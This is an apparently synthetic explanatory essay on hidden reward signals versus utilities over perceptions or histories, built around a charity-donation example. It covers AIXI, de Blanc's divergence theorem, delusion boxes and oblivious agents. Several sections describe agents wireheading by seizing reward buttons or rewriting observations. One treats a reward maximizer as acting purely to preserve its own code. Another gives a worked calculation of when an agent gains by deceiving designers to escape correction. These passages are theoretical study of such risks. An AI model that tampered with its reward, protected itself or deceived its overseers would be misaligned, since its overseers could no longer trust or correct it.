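# Can a hidden reward signal capture human values, and how does it differ from a utility determined by perceptions?

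## Rewards, utilities and what it means to capture a person's values

A hidden reward is a number that a model of the world assigns to each moment and that the person in the model never observes. One way to describe human values mathematically is to say that a person values whatever would maximize the sum of these rewards. The idea is adapted from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, although in that field the agent ordinarily receives each reward as it comes. A rival description uses a utility function, which scores whole courses of events based only on what the person perceives.

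A charitable gift illustrates the difference between a hidden reward signal and a utility determined by perceptions. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay about agents that pursue things they do not directly perceive, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica. She donates to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets, to save a stranger in Africa. Suppose she never learns whether the stranger lived. Alice cares about the stranger, not only about having donated. We could model the value she places on the stranger's survival in several ways. We could attach it to the satisfaction she feels as she pays, make it depend on everything she ever sees and does, or attach it to the state of a village she will never visit. We could also have the environment generate a reward when the stranger lives, and count that reward towards Alice's goal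 even though she never observes it.

### Agents, perceptions and histories

To state these options exactly, we divide the model into an agent and an environment. At each step the agent acts and the environment returns a perception, which is everything the agent receives at that step. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), a perception consists of an observation and possibly a reward. The history up to step $t$ is the sequence of actions and perceptions $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots a_t e_t$. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next perception, given the history and the latest action. Alice's payment is an action and the charity's thank-you letter is a perception. The stranger's survival is neither, so it is not part of her history.

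By the usual convention in reinforcement learning, whatever the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment. This includes muscles, sense organs and the machinery that computes rewards, even when that machinery is inside the agent's own body. The part of a person's brain that computes rewards therefore counts as environment for the purposes of the model, which is why it makes sense to speak of a brain "writing" a person's rewards.

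Alice does not know which environment she is in. Her prior is the set of probabilities she gives to the possibilities before observing anything. Suppose she gives 0.8 to the hypothesis that the nets arrive and the stranger lives, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that thieves take the nets and the stranger dies. Observations normally change these probabilities, because each hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the observation. But if the charity sends the same letter either way, the letter doesn't change Alice's probabilities, and she still gives 0.8 to the first hypothesis when she dies.

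AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised, takes this picture to its limit because its prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines the agent's action at step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps as
$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$
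Each $q$ is a program that takes in actions and puts out perceptions when a universal computer $U$ runs it. AIXI drops every program that contradicts what it has perceived so far and weights the others by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. It then averages the total future reward over the perceptions that these programs predict, picking the best action at each later step. No computer can carry this out exactly. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, which means that a computer can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, though nobody can tell in general when they have settled. AIXI's reward is part of its perception, since $r_k$ stands beside $o_k$ in the output of $q$, and this is what matters for Alice. Hutter's original paper of 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence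 based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already divides each input into a regular part and a "credit".

### Reward, utility and discounting

Each reward belongs to a single step. Suppose Alice's gift has a reward of −2 at step 1, the thank-you letter has a reward of 1 at step 2, and the stranger's survival has a reward of 10 at step 3 (death has 0). Keeping the money gives 0 at every step. Alice assigns a probability of 0.8 to the stranger's survival if she gives, so the expected reward at step 3 is 8. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. The reward at step 2 is multiplied by the factor, and the reward at step 3 by its square.

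| | Step 1: she pays | Step 2: the letter | Step 3: the stranger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | −2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | −2 | 0.9 | 6.48 | 5.38 |
| Discount factor 0.3 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.72 | −0.98 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 she gives, and with 0.3 she keeps her money. If only the rewards for what she perceives are counted, she keeps it at any discount factor, because the rewards from the first two steps always total less than zero. Delivering the 10 units to her at step 3 would not fix this, because she would learn from receiving them that the stranger had lived.

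A utility function scores whole courses of events. Adding up undiscounted rewards gives one such function: 9 for giving when the stranger lives, −1 for giving when the stranger dies, and 0 for keeping the money. The expected utility of giving is then 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, as in the table. But a utility function doesn't have to add up rewards. Someone who judges a life by its worst moment would score giving at −2 whether the stranger lives or dies, and so would keep the money. The function's input matters as much as its form. The courses of events that score 9 and −1 look identical to Alice, so a utility function that depends only on her perceptions must score them the same.

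Besides expressing impatience, discounting keeps the total finite when bounded rewards go on forever, and it can make problems solvable that otherwise have no solution. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$. Without discounting there is no best plan, because waiting one more step always gives a slightly larger reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best time to press is the fourth step.

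In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, stated what the field calls the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts, near enough, to maximizing the expected total of a received scalar signal (a single number). The hypothesis is now so widely assumed that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions that need rethinking. There are now theorems about which preferences such a total can and cannot express.

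Alice's case makes the word "received" hard to interpret. Bowling, Martin, Abel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the word needs an interpretation. They call goals subjective when the reward can be constructed from the agent's own observations, and objective otherwise. On the subjective reading, they treat goals as preferences over histories, or over probability distributions on histories when chance is involved. Wyeth and Hutter depart further from Sutton by replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function. Continuity here means roughly that events late enough in the history have very little effect on the score. They suggest in a footnote that this wider class may also be better for modelling human cognition. That may be right, but it does not yet help with Alice, because their utility function still takes a history as its input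 and the stranger is not in the history.

### Wireheading

An agent that wants to receive reward may wirehead, which means obtaining reward by acting on the reward signal itself instead of on what the signal should track. The term comes from experiments on rats. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Olds and Milner reported in 1954 that rats neglected eating to activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centers. In later experiments described by Hibbard in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), rats given a choice between food and stimulation preferred stimulation to the point of starvation.

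*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that earns 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one works out that it could alter its sensors so that they always report 1. AIXI has the same weakness once its reward depends on something within its reach. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what changes when an agent is part of the world it acts on, gives the example of a button that AIXI's programmers press when they like what it does. Taking control of the button is a better way for AIXI to maximize reward than finding out what the programmers want.

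Ring and Orseau quantify this with a "delusion box", a device in the environment that rewrites an agent's observations before they reach it. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $r$, which is less than 1, be the average reward it expects without using the box. The box gives a constant reward of 1, so a plan to use it is worth at least $p$. A plan to leave it alone is worth at most $rp + (1 - p)$, which assumes the full reward of 1 if no box exists. Using the box is therefore worth more once $p$ exceeds $1/(2 - r)$. If $r$ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71, and exploration can bring $p$ arbitrarily close to 1.

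Hutter thought a robot with an AIXI brain would probably not take drugs, because death would leave it with little long-term reward, though he pointed readers to Ring and Orseau's work. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because the delusion box is assumed to keep delivering reward, whereas Hutter's drug kills the user. A far-sighted reward maximizer therefore has good reason to avoid wireheading that would kill it, but so far we have seen no reason for it to avoid safe wireheading.

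Wireheading is narrower than reward hacking, the general name for exploiting a badly specified reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself, from ordinary reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but fits the real objective poorly. Alice would be doing something like reward hacking if she chose charities by the warmth of their thank-you letters, and wireheading if she took a pill that produced the satisfaction of having given.

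### Three meanings of "capture"

Whether a hidden reward captures Alice's values depends on whether it is meant to represent her preferences, cause or predict her behaviour, or determine what is good for her. A reward that does one of these need not do the others.

A reward represents Alice's preferences if ranking her options by expected total reward gives the same order as her own ranking. Even this link is an assumption. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) identifies it in the work of Bowling and colleagues, who assume that a reward expresses a preference between policies (rules for choosing actions) just when the totals it produces rank the outcomes consistently with that preference. The definition doesn't require the reward to exist anywhere in the world, and the numbers may only be a way of recording her preferences. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards −2, 1 and 10 represent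 a preference for giving, and −4, 2 and 20 represent it equally well.

Claiming that an actual signal shapes what a person does requires more than bookkeeping. Hibbard makes this kind of claim about mammals, writing that their brains generate reward and aversion signals that define their motives, much as a utility function does for an artificial agent. The evidence for such a claim comes from experiments that change the signal and check whether behaviour follows, as it did with the rats. Prediction doesn't require a causal link, since Alice's past bank transfers might forecast her next gift very well without causing it.

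If a reward has authority, a higher total means that things go better for the person, and she would be mistaken to think otherwise. The rats show that a signal can control behaviour without having authority, since starvation was not good for them. A reward can also represent a person's choices without having authority. If it were fitted to the choices of a compulsive gambler, it would rank another hour at the machine above going home, and the next morning the gambler might agree that the ranking was accurate but wish that it were not.

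That wish points to the gambler's endorsed values. Endorsed values are those a person would stand by on reflection, as opposed to what reinforces the person's behaviour. Reflection here requires time to think, the relevant facts, and no interference with the thinking. The definition leaves open, among other things, how much reflection is enough and whether more of it would always lead to the same values.

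Robert Nozick's experience machine, proposed in 1974, offers its user the most pleasant delusions available but leaves them useless to the real world. Everitt and Hutter observe that an agent that maximizes the reward it receives would enter the machine, while an agent whose utility depends on the state of the environment would not. People who refuse the machine on reflection are rejecting the reward they would receive inside it as the measure of their values. Their refusal doesn't settle whether a hidden reward could capture those values, because the machine can offer only experiences and nobody experiences a hidden reward.

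Endorsed values can also extend beyond a person's own good. Alice might still endorse her gift after any amount of reflection while granting that it did nothing for her, so a reward that fully determined what is good for Alice could still leave out her concern for the stranger. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the counterpart to endorsed values is a "true utility function" that scores states of the world. Their agent does not know this function and must learn it from rewards. They can assume that the function exists because they are designing an agent to serve it. For a person, it is an open question whether reflection would produce a single function.

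## Utility determined by perceptions

A utility function is perception-determined if its value depends only on the agent's sequence of perceptions. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) uses such a function, $u$, which takes an infinite sequence of perceptions $e_1 e_2 e_3 \ldots$ and returns a real number. The agent's actions matter only through the perceptions they lead to. De Blanc admits in the abstract to "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption", probably this one. In the body of the paper, he calls it perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves.

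A history-determined utility, $u(a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots)$, depends on actions as well as perceptions. For an agent that follows a single deterministic rule, this adds nothing, because the rule and the perceptions determine the actions. But it matters when different courses of action lead to the same perceptions. Suppose Alice has two godchildren, Ben and Cora, and can afford one present a year. She wants each child to get one present over two years. The shop sends her the same receipt whichever child she picks, and she never hears from the children. A history-determined utility can be 1 if she picks different children and 0 if she picks the same child twice. A perception-determined utility must give all four possible sequences of choices the same score, because Alice sees the same two receipts in every case.

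The sum of visible rewards is a special case of perception-determined utility. If each perception $e_t$ contains a reward $r_t$, then $u = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \ldots$, with discount factor $\gamma$, depends only on perceptions. AIXI's total reward is the undiscounted case.

Many utilities over histories are not naturally sums of this kind, and Alice's wish to be fair is one of them. Suppose each present brought her a reward that depended only on the child and the year, and write $f_1(B)$ for the reward for choosing Ben in the first year, and so on. The two fair histories require $f_1(B) + f_2(C) = 1$ and $f_1(C) + f_2(B) = 1$, so the four numbers must add up to 2. The two unfair histories require $f_1(B) + f_2(B) = 0$ and $f_1(C) + f_2(C) = 0$, so the same four numbers must add up to 0, which is a contradiction. A second-year reward that depended on the first year's choice would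 avoid this, but that amounts to scoring the whole history at the end and calling the score a reward. Somebody would still have to send the score to Alice for her to see it.

### Why unbounded utilities diverge

De Blanc's main result is that if a utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined under a prior like AIXI's, which assigns some probability to every computable environment. An agent therefore can't choose between policies by comparing their expected utilities.

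For example, suppose Alice's utility is the total number of lives saved that the charity's letters report to her. A program that generates a letter reporting $10^{100}$ lives is only slightly longer than one that generates a letter reporting a single life, because $10^{100}$ can be written briefly. If it is 50 bits longer, the hypothesis has a prior probability about $10^{15}$ times lower but gives a utility $10^{100}$ times higher. Other short programs print far larger numbers.

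Besides the choice of input, the theorem rests on assumptions about the prior and about the utility:

- The prior gives every computable environment a probability above zero. There is also a computable function that, given a program for an environment, returns a positive lower bound on that environment's probability. A prior that gives the $i$th program a weight proportional to $2^{-i}$ satisfies this.
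- The utility is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can inspect a finite beginning of a perception sequence and certify that the utility will be at least some whole number whatever follows, and that these certified numbers have no ceiling. Every computable utility without an upper bound qualifies, though the utility itself need not be computable.

The proof finds environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks.

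1. For any target $m$, a program can find a finite sequence of perceptions that certifies a utility of at least $m$. The certifying program may run forever on some sequences, so the search runs it on all of them in parallel, a few steps at a time.
2. Take any program that prints a number and halts. From it we can build an environment that reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far, runs the program, and then shows the agent perceptions worth at least the printed number. The environment ignores the agent's actions, so it is worth this much under every policy.
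3. Let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints. No computable function keeps up with $B$. If some computable function $f$ stayed above it everywhere, we could write a program that looks up its own position $m$ in the list and prints $f(m)$. Then $B(m)$ would be at least $f(m)$, although $f(m)$ was supposed to be larger than $B(m)$. Adding a constant to $f$ extends the argument to functions that fall behind only finitely often, so $B$ overtakes every computable function infinitely many times.
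4. By the assumption on the prior, some computable function $g(n)$ is at least as large as 1 divided by the probability of any environment built from the first $n$ programs. Since $B$ overtakes $g$ infinitely often, there are infinitely many environments whose utility is at least 1 divided by their probability.
5. Each of these environments adds at least 1 to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot settle on a finite value.

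Gathering evidence doesn't help the agent, because every environment in the construction predicted the agent's past perceptions with certainty, so Bayes' rule can never lower that environment's probability. If the utility also has no lower limit, the same argument applied to $-u$ shows that the expectation is undefined. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) gives an earlier, simpler version of the result, in which the agent feeds a single input to an unknown function and values the output. In that setting, a computable utility has convergent expectations exactly when it is bounded.

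De Blanc lists several ways to keep expected utility from diverging. The simplest is to bound the utility, which guarantees convergence. Discounted sums of bounded rewards are already bounded in this way. Another is to consider fewer environments. A third is to use an uncomputable utility, such as the length of the shortest program that generates the perceptions, which is unbounded but has finite expectations. One could also define utility on something other than perceptions. The theorem would then no longer apply, but de Blanc warns that expectations might still diverge, depending on the utility, and that the argument might generalize. The theorem is therefore mainly an argument against unbounded utilities, and objections to defining utility on perceptions need a different basis.

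### The delusion box

The strongest evidence on that point comes from the delusion box, the device introduced earlier that rewrites an agent's observations before they reach it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) split the environment into an inner environment and the box. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything. Ring and Orseau ask what four agents would do with the box. All four are variants of AIXI that learn about their environment in the same way and differ only in their utility and in how they weight future steps.

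| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on future steps | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The visible reward, between 0 and 1 | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step | Yes, if the box is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction of the next observation | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
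| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more environments its history has ruled out | All on one step a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

The reward-maximizing agent uses the box to give itself reward. It can leave its other observations unaltered, so it still sees the world accurately.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal, but its goal is a condition on observations, and the box can produce any observations. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal is 3 steps long, while achieving the goal in the inner environment takes 10 steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so achieving the goal in the inner environment is worth $2^{-10}$. Using the box is worth at least $2^{-3}$ times the probability that it exists. The agent therefore uses the box once it considers that probability greater than $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%.

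The prediction-seeking agent does best in a predictable environment. It makes many errors while learning to predict a complicated world, but fewer while learning that the world contains a delusion box. Once it assigns more than half of the remaining probability to environments with a box, it programs the box to show something predictable, such as the same observation at every step, and makes no more errors.

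Dictating its own observations through the box would be useless to the knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with its history $h$, so it gains utility by ruling environments out. Observations it has dictated to the box cannot distinguish one environment with a box from another, so they cannot push $\rho(h)$ below the total probability of all such environments, whereas observations from the real world can. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an idealized agent that already knows its environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present their results as "statements" with supporting arguments and do not claim rigorous theorems throughout.

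The first two agents have perception-determined utilities. The other two have history-determined ones, because what an agent should predict, or which environments it can rule out, depends on its actions as well as its perceptions. The knowledge-seeker shows that a utility over histories doesn't always lead to self-deception, and that an agent can prefer real observations even if its utility doesn't refer to unobserved facts. But it wants only information from the world. If Alice were a knowledge-seeker, she might go to great lengths to find out whether the stranger had lived and be equally satisfied with either answer.

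Ring and Orseau compare using the box to using drugs. They find the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents more like human drug users than the reward-maximizer is, because those two have to blind themselves to the world to maximize their utility.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can overwrite the agent's code, so being blind to the world becomes dangerous. In a simplified case, the agent's code can be either the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output zeros. The best possible reward-maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it exists. The prediction-seeker faces a conflict, since it must watch the world to stay safe but makes errors whenever it watches. Even an agent with a perception-determined utility may thus watch the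 real world closely, but only the part that could interrupt its supply of good perceptions.

### From rewards to utilities over histories

Anja Heinisch (2012), in *Universal agents and utility functions*, proposed replacing AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function. Heinisch wanted to tie the agent to patterns in the environment, so that it would no longer benefit from seizing control of the reward. Only that term in AIXI's definition changes:
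$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} u(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_m e_m) \sum_{q:\,q(a_1..a_m)=e_1..e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$
Here $u(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_m e_m)$ scores the whole history. Setting $u$ equal to the sum of the rewards in the perceptions gives back the original AIXI. Heinisch considered the new version strictly harder to specify, because the designer has to know the whole utility function in advance, and strictly safer for the same reason.

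The claim about safety is doubtful, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fits Heinisch's definition and still uses the delusion box. Alex Mennen raised the underlying problem in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*. The utility still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what happens outside it. Including the actions helps a little, since the utility can penalize actions that look like wireheading. But Mennen expects the agent to exploit any gap in the list of penalties, so the list would have to be perfect. Mennen instead proposes applying the utility to a model of the world behind the perceptions, as Hibbard had done earlier.

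Heinisch returned to the problem in *Save the princess* (2013) with a joke in which designers score the actions that they think will rescue a damsel in distress, but the agent finds it much easier to save a princess by playing *Super Mario*. Heinisch argues that an agent with a well-specified utility would never choose to build a delusion box. This argument assumes most of what it sets out to prove, because it supposes that the designers have identified every environment in which a given action would build a delusion box and have given that action a utility of zero there.

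A further difficulty arises when the utility function can change. Heinisch imagines a screen that displays the agent's current goal, which may differ from one step to the next, and describes three agents:

- The first pursues the goal on the screen now and plans as if it would never change.
- The second anticipates the changes and adds up how well it will do at each step by the goal displayed at that step.
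- The third cares only about how its whole history will score by the last goal displayed.

Orseau and Ring devised a bargain that can be offered to each of these three agents, in which the agent gets maximal utility in exchange for becoming a simpleton that always takes the same action. The third agent always accepts. The second accepts if the loss, measured by its present goal, is smaller than the future gain, which Heinisch likens to people who choose bliss over the power to achieve things. The first agent's choice depends on whether its present goal covers such a change. Heinisch preferred the second agent but conceded in the discussion that it would wirehead in some circumstances. All three agents still take their standard of success from their histories, because the screen is part of what they perceive, so an agent that can influence the screen can influence the standard.

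### When a best policy exists

Heinisch's agent plans over a finite number of steps, with finitely many possible actions and perceptions, so it can reach only finitely many histories and its expected utility is always finite. With an unlimited future, expected utility can again diverge, as in de Blanc's result. Even if utility is bounded, the agent may then have no best policy, as in the earlier example of the button that yields slightly more the longer the agent waits.

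Wyeth and Hutter rule out both problems by requiring continuity. For any infinite history, the highest and lowest scores among all continuations of its first $n$ steps must both approach the history's own score as $n$ grows. When there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions, this also forces the utility to be bounded. If it were unbounded, at least one of the finitely many first steps would allow unbounded scores, as would at least one second step after it, and so on. Together, these steps would form an infinite history for which the range of scores still possible after $n$ steps never narrowed as $n$ grew, which continuity forbids.

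Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility. Their proof starts with an infinite series of policies whose expected utilities approach the best attainable level. There are only finitely many first actions, so infinitely many of these policies must share one. Infinitely many of those must also agree on how to respond to each possible first perception, and the same holds at every later step. These shared choices define a limiting policy, and because the utility is continuous, this policy achieves the best attainable level. The last step fails in the button example because the utility there is not continuous. Waiting until step 2, 3 or 4 to press the button gives a utility of 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4, and these values approach 1 as the wait grows, but the limiting policy never presses the button and gets a utility of 0.

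Some recognizable values fail the continuity test. For example, a person might score an endless life at 1 if it contains no broken promise and at 0 otherwise. However many promises this person has kept so far, the final score could still be 0 or 1, so the utility is not continuous. Keeping every promise is still a best policy, which shows that continuity is not necessary for a best policy to exist, although it is sufficient. The utility would be continuous if the deduction for a first broken promise shrank toward zero the later it came, but late betrayals would then hardly count.

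### Histories that end early

Some of the programs in AIXI's prior produce a few perceptions and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs, so the probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next perceptions can add up to less than 1. A general utility function must deal with the missing probability.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. On this interpretation, the utility function must also score finite histories. When utility is based on rewards, the natural score is the discounted total up to death, which is the same as assuming zero reward at every later step.

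Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment that offers two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth
$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \ldots = 1.$$
An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its $t$th reward with probability $2^{-t}$, so this policy is worth
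$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \ldots\right) = \tfrac23,$$
which is less than the value of always choosing the safe action.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance about how the history continues, and valuing each policy by the worst continuation. When all rewards are zero or more and zero is possible, the worst continuation is an endless run of zeros, so the two readings give the same values. In the perilous environment, the lowest reward is 1. A history that breaks off before the first reward then counts as 1 instead of 0, one that breaks off after a single reward of 2 counts as 1.5, and one that breaks off after two counts as 1.75. Weighting these values by their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives 4/3 for always choosing action 2. The safe policy is worth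 1, so under the ignorance reading the agent should take the risk.

The same rewards thus make opposite policies optimal, depending on how the utility scores a history that stops. The zero point also matters, because on the death reading an agent whose rewards are all negative does best by ending its history as soon as it can. Wyeth and Hutter note that Martin and colleagues studied such suicidal agents. The ignorance reading has a technical advantage, because a computer can approximate its values from below even in some cases where such approximation fails on the death reading. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

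Under either reading, Alice's utility function cannot depend on what happens after she dies. It can assign any score to a life that ends at step $t$, but that score must be the same whether or not the stranger outlives her.

### Worlds that look the same forever

If two worlds would always give Alice the same perceptions, whatever she did, then any given course of action produces the same history in both. A utility determined by history must therefore assign that course of action the same value in both worlds. This is true however long Alice lives and however complex the utility function is.

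A utility that depends on actions as well as perceptions can penalize some uses of a delusion box, but not all. Suppose Alice programs a box to show her letters from the stranger, and these match, word for word, the letters a living stranger would have sent. A perception-determined utility assigns the same value to this situation as to the real correspondence. A history-determined utility can assign it a lower value, because Alice's history includes the act of programming the box. But if somebody else installed the box before her history began, her actions and perceptions are the same as in the real correspondence, so a history-determined utility also assigns both situations the same value.

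Alice's original gift needs no such device, because the charity sends the same letter whether the stranger lives or dies. She could give that history the expected utility of 7 calculated earlier. If she could learn the truth, she would reject that score as too low if the stranger had lived and far too high if the stranger had died.

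## A reward the agent never sees

The score of Alice's gift can depend on whether the stranger lives only if the model includes something outside her history that varies with the stranger's fate. A hidden reward tape provides this. Each candidate environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and writes on two output tapes. It writes observations on one tape, which the agent receives, and a reward for every step on the other, which the agent can never read. The agent tries to maximize the expected total on the reward tape.

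With the rewards from the earlier example, Alice's two hypotheses differ on only one of the tapes:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Observation tape | Reward tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nets arrive | 0.8 | Receipt, letter, nothing further | −2, 1, 10 |
| Thieves take the nets | 0.2 | Receipt, letter, nothing further | −2, 1, 0 |

As before, the expected total is 7 and Alice gives. If thieves took the nets, she would have done better by her own standard to keep her money, but she will never learn this from what she perceives.

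The agents in the previous section can't have such a reward, because environments like de Blanc's return only a perception at each step. A hidden tape can also remove an agent's motive for wireheading. If Alice is sure that the tape gives a reward of 10 when a stranger is alive, she gains nothing from a delusion box that forges the stranger's letters. But if she thought the tape gave that reward whenever she read a happy letter, she would want the forgeries.

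The change to AIXI's formula looks small:
$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \sum_{q:\,q(a_1..a_m)=o_1..o_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,[r^q_k + \ldots + r^q_m]$$
Here $r^q_t$ is the reward that program $q$ writes on the hidden tape at step $t$, and $q(a_1..a_m)$ denotes only the program's observations. The sum of rewards has moved inside the sum over programs, because two programs can produce identical observations but write different rewards. The agent still rules out every program that contradicts its observations, but it can no longer rule out a program for getting the rewards wrong.

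This makes the choice of prior much more important than it was for AIXI. Adding an instruction to flip the sign of the rewards turns any program into one that produces the same observations and the opposite rewards. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the reversed program has 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and no observation will reduce that fraction. A prior that covers every two-tape program therefore covers every way of attaching rewards to events, and what the agent counts as good depends on which of these can be written as short programs. To describe Alice, we have to restrict the prior to programs whose reward tape follows her rule, such as 10 for a living stranger. The rule then represents her values, and the probabilities over programs represent her uncertainty about the world.

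### Hidden from whom

People may call a reward hidden because conscious thought cannot examine it, because it never reaches the process that changes the person's behaviour, or because nobody else can see it. These come apart in familiar cases:

| Case | Can the agent examine it? | Does learning use it? | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pleasure that someone keeps private | Yes | Yes | No |
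| A craving that someone cannot explain | No | Yes | No |
| The result that trains a chess-playing network | No | Yes | Yes |
| The stranger's survival | No | No | In part |

The last entry is "in part" because a nurse in the village may know that the stranger lived, but not how much this matters to Alice.

Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes building "oblivious" agents, in which part of the utility function is a black box. An oblivious agent can use the box to score a state it is considering, but it cannot look inside, and it forgets the score once it has chosen an action. It also loses utility for anything it learns about the box's contents, and it cannot delete what it has learned. When the designers correct its behaviour, they reveal something about the hidden function. Garcia argues that a clever enough agent will therefore work out what its designers want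 and do that, to avoid being corrected.

The argument depends on how likely a correction is. Suppose the black box gives 10 to a state the designers would hate and 6 to one they would like, and a correction subtracts 5. If correction is certain, the bad state is worth 5 and the agent prefers the good one. If the agent has an even chance of escaping notice, the bad state is worth 7.5 and the agent prefers it. Garcia replies that a large enough penalty deters any agent that isn't certain it can deceive its designers. But in this example the penalty must exceed 8 for an agent with an even chance of escaping and 400 for one with a 99% chance, and the designers have to set it before they know how good the agent will be at deception. Garcia reports no experiments and doubts that they are possible yet.

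Garcia's agent consults its hidden function, whereas no part of an agent with a hidden tape ever reads the tape. A chess-playing network is an intermediate case. The network may receive only the position on the board, while a separate program, the optimizer, receives the result of the game and uses it to adjust the network's internal settings. The reward therefore shapes everything the network learns, even though the network never perceives it.

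A reward hidden from the agent's learning process as well as its observations cannot reinforce anything, because reinforcement requires a causal path from the reward to whatever changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose Alice's tendency to give grew by a tenth of each reward. A reward of 10 would strengthen the tendency by 1 and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged, so some mechanism in her would need to register which reward had occurred. No mechanism in her registers this if the tape is hidden. We could reverse the sign of every number on the tape, and Alice's beliefs and habits would change in the same way as long as her observations stayed the same.

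Alice can still have the tape as her goal because she has beliefs about what is on it. She gives because, under her hypotheses, the stranger's survival carries a reward of 10. That link must have come from something other than the tape, such as her upbringing, natural selection or rewards that did reach her. Brain signals that strengthen behaviour do affect the person, so they are not on a hidden tape in this sense, even if the person is never aware of them.

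A reward hidden only from outsiders poses a different problem, because the agent may perceive it perfectly well. Observers must infer the reward from the agent's behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied agents whose degree of rationality is unknown. They found an ambiguity about the agents' rewards that observing them in more environments cannot resolve.

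### A reward that no experiment can reveal

Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) gives the most detailed mathematical treatment of rewards that an agent doesn't perceive. She starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which the environment is always in some state. Each action moves the environment to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the action and the current state, and produces an observation that may reveal little about the new state. In Kosoy's version, the reward depends on the state but isn't part of the observation.

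An agent in this model may be unable to learn what to do. In Kosoy's example, the agent has two actions, which we can call left and right, and it always receives the same observation. There are two hypotheses:

- On the first, going left always leads to a state with a reward of 1, and going right to a state with a reward of 0.
- On the second, the rewards are the other way round.

The agent knows how much each state is worth, but not which action leads to the better one. None of its actions are irreversible, because the right action takes it to the better state at any step. But every observation is the same, so no experiment can favour either hypothesis about which action is right, and the best policy under one hypothesis is the worst under the other.

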